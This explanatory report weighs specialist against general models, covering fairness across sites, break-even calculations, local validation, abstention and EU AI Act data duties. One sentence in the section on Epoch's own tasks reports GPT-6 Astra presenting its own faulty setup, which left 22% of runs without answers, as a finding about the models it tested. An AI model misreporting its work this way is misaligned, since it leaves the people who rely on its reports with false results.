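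| 28 pixels | 56 pixels | 0.60% | 0.33% | 0.00% | 0.17% | 0.45 |

The Gini coefficient fell in two cases and rose in one, but the false match rates of the African, Asian and Indian groups rose in all three cases. Each rate comes from about 3,000 pairs, so 0.03% is a single false match and only the larger differences are informative.

The same study shows the danger of choosing a model by testing it on an imitation of the target data. Training at 28 pixels gave the best results on artificially shrunken test faces, but on real low-resolution faces it gave worse results than no special training.

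### Fairness that does not move between hospitals

Reducing a gap between groups in one place does not ensure that it stays small elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied models that detect disease in medical images, mainly chest X-rays. The models' features encoded patients' race, sex and age, and models that encoded these more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Resampling, group DRO and domain-adversarial training could all narrow those gaps on new patients from the same source as the training data, with little loss of overall performance.

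The models with the smallest gaps at the hospital where they were trained were often not the fairest at other hospitals. Hospitals differ in their equipment, patients and disease rates, so a correction fitted to one may not suit another. Yang and colleagues also compared rules for choosing a model without data from the new hospital. On average, choosing the model whose features encoded the least information about patients' demographics gave smaller gaps at the new hospital than choosing the model that had been fairest at the original one.

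## How much should generality count when choosing a model?

Generality should count for more the more often a model will meet unfamiliar cases and the more serious its errors on them would be. A buyer can use measured accuracies to calculate when a generalist model, trained on many domains, becomes a better choice than a specialist trained for one. It is harder to predict how the mix of cases will change after the purchase. Disagreements about generality are mostly about how to deal with that uncertainty and who should do so.

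### The break-even share

Suppose a buyer has tested two models on both kinds of data:

| Model | Accuracy on source data | Accuracy on target data |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 94% | 70% |
| Generalist | 90% | 84% |

If a share t of future cases come from the target, overall accuracy in percent is

specialist = 94 − 24t

generalist = 90 − 6t

The two models score the same when 18t = 4, so the generalist scores higher once more than about 22% of cases are target cases. The specialist scores 91.6% and the generalist 89.4% when target cases make up 10% of the total, compared with 82% and 87% when they make up half.

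In general, if the specialist leads by a points on the source and the generalist leads by b points on the target, the break-even share of target data is a / (a + b). The formula doesn't include the size of each model's own drop. A third model that scored 69% on both kinds of data would have no drop, but it would never be the best choice.

### What errors and answers cost

The calculation so far counts every error equally. If an error on a target case is c times as harmful as one on a source case, the break-even share becomes 4 / (4 + 14c). The generalist is then worth choosing once target cases exceed about 5% of the total if c = 5, or about 59% if c = 1/5.

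Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose that in 100 source cases the specialist misses two diseases and raises four false alarms, while the generalist misses one and raises nine false alarms. The specialist makes six errors and the generalist makes ten. But if a miss does more than five times as much harm as a false alarm, the generalist does less harm overall, even on the kind of cases the specialist was built for.

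Running costs usually favour the specialist. Claude Fable 5.2, a leading general language model from Anthropic, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. At those prices, a 500-token answer to a 2,000-token question costs 3.6 cents. If the generalist in the example cost that much and the specialist cost almost nothing to run, the generalist would pay for itself only when

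(18t − 4) / 100 × cost of an error > $0.036

If an error costs $10, the break-even share of target cases rises only from 22% to 24%. If an error costs $1, it is 42%. If an error costs less than about 26 cents, the generalist doesn't pay for itself even if every case is a target case. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, likewise remark that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks.

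Speed also matters when someone is waiting for an answer. Fable 5.2 can answer 2.5 times as fast for double the price, or 7.2 cents for the same question. A small specialised model on the buyer's own computers may be fast enough without paying extra, and it stays the same until the buyer changes it. A supplier can replace a hosted model, which makes the buyer's earlier tests out of date. For a narrow and stable task, such as sorting one company's standard forms, these advantages can easily outweigh a general model's better results on kinds of data that the task never involves. A hospital that can use only its own machines may still want a small medical language model for the same reasons.

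### When the mix is uncertain

Buyers seldom know t. Suppose target cases could make up anything from 5% to 30% of the total, with every share in that range equally likely. Four reasonable rules then give different answers:

| Rule | Specialist | Generalist | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected accuracy | 89.8% | 89.0% | Specialist |
| Highest accuracy in the worst plausible mix | 86.8% | 88.2% | Generalist |
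| Highest worst-group accuracy | 70% | 84% | Generalist |
| Smallest possible regret | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | Specialist |

Expected accuracy depends only on the average share, here 17.5%, because each model's accuracy is a straight-line function of t. If some errors are worse than others, the rule becomes to choose the model with the lowest expected loss. This rule suits a buyer who will face many such decisions, since good and bad luck should roughly even out.

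Both models do worst when t, the share of cases from the target, is at the top of its range, 30%. The second rule therefore means choosing the generalist, which does better there. That result depends on where the buyer sets the upper limit. With a limit of 20%, the specialist would win by 89.2% to 88.8%. Regret is how far the chosen model could fall short of the other. The specialist can fall short by at most 1.4 points, when t is 30%, and the generalist by at most 3.1 points, when t is 5%.

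Worst-group accuracy ignores how common each group is. A buyer who chose by it would prefer a model that is 71% accurate on everyone to the specialist, even if only one case in a thousand came from the target. That seems absurd for sorting forms. It is more reasonable when the groups are made up of people, because someone in the target group faces a 30% error rate from the specialist however rare the group is, and a benefit to other people does not compensate them. A workable compromise is to set a minimum accuracy for every group and choose the model with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it. A minimum of 80% would rule out the specialist.

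### The case for generality

The strongest argument for generality is that inputs change even when nobody decides to use a model for something new. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) argues against demanding broad generality, but it lists many ways a medical model's data can shift. Intensive-care units began to ventilate patients with smaller breaths, which improved survival, so models trained before the change had learned from patients who were more likely to die. Bedside monitors differ in how often they take readings. A pandemic that strains a health system changes how patients' characteristics relate to infections caught in hospital. A buyer who tested a model only on last year's patients would not have measured how well it performs under any of these conditions.

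A model can also have a good overall score but do badly on one group. If 5% of cases come from the target, the specialist scores 92.8% overall even though it is wrong on 30% of the target cases. Testing on data from elsewhere can reveal shortcuts that local tests miss, such as relying on the metal tokens in the X-ray scans.

Some places lack the data to train a good specialist model. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021) warn in *Generalisability through local validation* that the repeated under-representation of data-poor regions may perpetuate global health inequity. A clinic with a few hundred records has little choice but to use a model from elsewhere, so it matters greatly to that clinic whether the developer aimed for a model that works in new settings.

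### The case for testing where the model is used

Futoma and colleagues reply with a story of two hospitals. Hospital A, a large referral centre, builds a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection. A prospective study finds that the model helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the model and gets poor results because it lacks hospital A's programme to control antibiotic use. Hospital A has no reason to stop using the model, because its own patients are no worse off for the failure at hospital B.

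Futoma and colleagues distinguish three levels of generality. A model may work only on the data used to develop it, also on later patients at the same site, or at new sites as well. They insist on the second level for any model in clinical use, but not the third. They argue that demanding the third often produces systems that are mediocre or poor at many sites instead of strong at one, because local practice is highly predictive and a universal model cannot use it. They do want broad generality when the goal is to understand a disease. For example, the findings of a study of which COVID-19 patients will have a dangerous immune reaction should not depend on which machine took the measurements.

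In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) criticize the usual test for medical models, which is to try them on one or two datasets from other institutions. Researchers often choose those datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places that will use the model. Youssef and colleagues add that some models should not work equally well everywhere. If a model predicted hospital readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need explaining, because patients, care and record-keeping differ between them. They propose that each site test a model before using it and repeat the test regularly afterwards.

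Their example of the alternative is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals received from the same supplier of electronic records. After criticism of the model's local performance, the supplier said it would tune it to each hospital's mix of patients. Some comparative evidence also supports local models. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of predictions in intensive care, reports that simpler models trained only on local data often beat complex ones trained elsewhere. It also reports that models of low and medium complexity transferred better between hospitals, so its results support using simpler models as much as training them locally.

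### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides want a model to be reliable where it is used, and neither objects to testing it there. Youssef and colleagues even call reliability across sites, time and populations "a necessary goal". The two sides disagree about whether one fixed model can achieve this or each site needs its own version. Futoma and colleagues suggest that the method, rather than the model, may generalise. Hospital B could follow hospital A's procedure for preparing data, training and monitoring, but apply it to its own patients.

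Whether specialization helps depends partly on the kind of shift between sites. In the infection example, the right prediction for otherwise identical patients differs between hospitals. No single model can be right at both unless its inputs include the antibiotic policy, or something that reveals it. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, λ is large. In face recognition and extractive question answering, the right answer doesn't depend on the site. Whether two photographs show the same person, for example, is the same wherever they are compared. Practised human readers also did nearly as well on Amazon reviews as on Wikipedia, which shows that one reader can handle both. The medical argument for local models is therefore much weaker for these two tasks, but the argument for local tests is just as strong.

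The trade-off between local performance and generality is also less inherent than Futoma and colleagues suggest. Averaging a fine-tuned CLIP network with the original improved accuracy both on data like that used for fine-tuning and on natural variations of it. Image classifiers that do better on data like their training data also usually do better on data that differs from it. The buyer should check whether there is a trade-off before giving up either local performance or generality.

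A harder disagreement is about how long local conditions will last. Hospital A's model relies on a kind of shortcut, a pattern that holds there but not in general, yet its predictions are useful while the policy stays in place. Of the two cues described earlier, one is right 90% of the time everywhere, while the other is right 95% of the time now but only 50% after conditions change. Suppose conditions change once in a year, and the hospital switches to the stable cue as soon as it notices.

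- If that takes one month, using the local cue gains 5 points for eleven months and loses 40 points for one. The hospital comes out ahead by an average of 1.25 points over the year.
- If it takes six months, the hospital ends up 17.5 points behind.

Local validation can make up for some lack of generality, but only at sites that test often and act on the results. A large teaching hospital may manage this, but a small clinic may not have enough staff or patients. Making every site responsible for its own testing would shift the work from vendors to the sites least able to do it. Vendors should at least have to show results from several settings before a sale, so that clinics can rule out products not worth testing. A clinic would still need to check a product that did well elsewhere.

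### One employer's own tasks

General language models raise the same problem, since buyers often compare them by a single index. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so the overall figure would mislead a company that wants a model for programming.

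Epoch also tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades their output against the requirements it sets for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these requirements on average. Hong then tested their successors and four other models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which came out in November 2026. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that top the index. Leading on many benchmarks therefore did not guarantee that a model could do Epoch's work.

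Average scores can also overstate how useful the work is. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task in the October test if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. But Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. The share of usable outputs may matter more to a buyer than the average grade.

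Epoch's results are also specific to its own work. When Kan and colleagues tried recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though it did badly at software engineering. Someone who needs help with contracts has little reason to trust a ranking based on how well models plan research at Epoch.

### Designing a local test

A local test should use a random sample of the inputs the model will receive, including the bad ones. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the police's face recognition software, photographers retook pictures that were out of focus and the laboratory set the originals aside. That is a sensible way to compare groups under similar conditions, but a police force can learn little from it about how well the software handles blurred pictures from a security camera.

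A simple random sample may contain too few people from small groups. If a group makes up 5% of cases, a sample of 500 will include about 25 of its members, and an accuracy of 84% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200 members, the margin would be about 5 points. Testers can sample small groups more heavily, report each group's accuracy separately, and weight the results by the groups' real shares to get overall accuracy.

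Both models should answer the same cases, because the difference in their accuracy then depends only on the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 60 such cases in a sample of 500, and the generalist is right on 38 of them and the other model on 22. The generalist leads by 16 cases, or 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. If each model had answered a separate sample of 500, the standard error would have been about 2 points, assuming both were around 88% accurate.

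Testers also need to fix the threshold before they see the results. If they choose it after testing 1,000 pairs of different people, they can set it just above the highest score and report no false matches, but the next 1,000 pairs may well produce some. If the threshold needs adjusting to local pictures, testers should use one part of the sample to adjust it and another to calculate the final score. The buyer can also use the first part to choose a method's settings, which avoids the problem DomainBed raises of choosing them without target data.

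Even an honest result of no errors leaves room for a substantial error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one error with a probability of more than 95%.

| Independent trials without an error | Error rate still possible |
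|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The trials must be independent, which several photographs of one person are not. If the software confuses somebody with a stranger in one picture, it will probably do so in the next. The laboratory's 3,513 searches for enrolled people came from only 401 subjects, or about 8.8 searches each. If results for the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of searches is

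3,513 / (1 + 7.8 × 0.5) ≈ 720

The same caution applies to the strictest threshold in that test, where 3,914 searches for absent people produced no false positives. If the searches were independent, a false-positive rate above 0.08% would be unlikely. If each person counts as one trial, that limit rises to 0.75% overall and 5% for the 60 Black women in the test. The true limits lie in between, depending on how similar each person's results are.

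A small test can make a system look fair when it isn't. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a vendor could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer people. The laboratory explained that it chose 401 subjects because fewer would have made real differences harder to detect. It is safer to decide in advance how large a gap would be unacceptable, and to pass the system only if the test is precise enough to rule out a gap that large. Making many comparisons creates the opposite risk of finding differences that aren't real. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

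### Silent trials and monitoring

Hospitals can often start by testing a model on historical records. Youssef and colleagues recommend a silent phase next, in which the model runs on real patients but nobody sees its predictions until staff compare them with what happened. Hospitals can also use the new data to tune the model, but they then need more data for a fair test.

A silent trial cannot show what happens once people act on the predictions. Futoma and colleagues mention a well-known case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A model trained on those records would predict lower risk for patients with asthma, and it would keep scoring well in a silent trial at any hospital with the same practice. If doctors then used the model to decide who needed intensive care, they might withhold the treatment that had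 kept those patients alive. To find such a fault, someone has to examine which inputs the model relies on and why. Staff also respond to predictions in different ways, so a hospital should keep measuring results after it starts using the model.

Monitoring also requires new labels. If a site checks 200 random cases a month, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 2.1 points, and a fall to 84% would usually be noticeable. Detecting a fall to 88% as clearly would take about 1,800 cases. Software can monitor unlabelled inputs with less work and may detect a new camera or a new type of patient within days, but it will miss a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same.

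A model that keeps learning from new data could adapt to such changes. Futoma and colleagues see enormous potential in this, but also serious difficulties for regulators. Each update changes the model, so the site has to repeat at least part of the test.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, discuss selective prediction, in which a system answers only when it is likely to be reliable and leaves other cases to someone else. This could let a buyer use the specialist model and still be protected when the inputs are unfamiliar.

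Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases come from the target. A detector flags 80% of them as unfamiliar and also wrongly flags 5% of the source cases, which makes 200 flagged cases in all. The specialist answers the rest. If flagged and unflagged cases of each kind are equally hard for the models, and people get 5% of the flagged cases wrong, the results are:

| Arrangement | Errors in 1,000 cases | Cases left to people |
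|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 108 | 0 |
| Generalist alone | 112 | 0 |
| Specialist, with flagged cases going to the generalist | 87 | 0 |
| Specialist, with flagged cases going to people | 68 | 200 |

Combining the models beats either one alone, so a buyer who can afford both may not need to choose. The detector is the weak point. Most methods for flagging unfamiliar images did far worse when the content was close to the training data than when it was distant, and a specialist can fail on inputs that look ordinary. Flagged cases may also come mostly from one group of people, who would then wait longer for an answer, so a buyer should measure the share of flagged cases for each group as well as the errors.

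### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to suit the setting in which they will be used. Under Article 10, the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible, in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must account for the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting as far as the purpose requires. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.

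The duty is closer to the local-validation position than to a demand for universal models, because it depends on where and on whom the developer intends the system to be used. A vendor that sells one product across Europe has a wider duty than a hospital that builds a model for its own wards. But the article sets no minimum number of people from each group, and the experiments with balanced face datasets showed that good data do not guarantee equal error rates. The Act covers accuracy separately, in Article 15. It also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and representative.

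These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include identifying people remotely by their faces but not one-to-one checks that only confirm someone's identity. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027 without changing the data duties. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Parts of the Act already apply, and it is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026).
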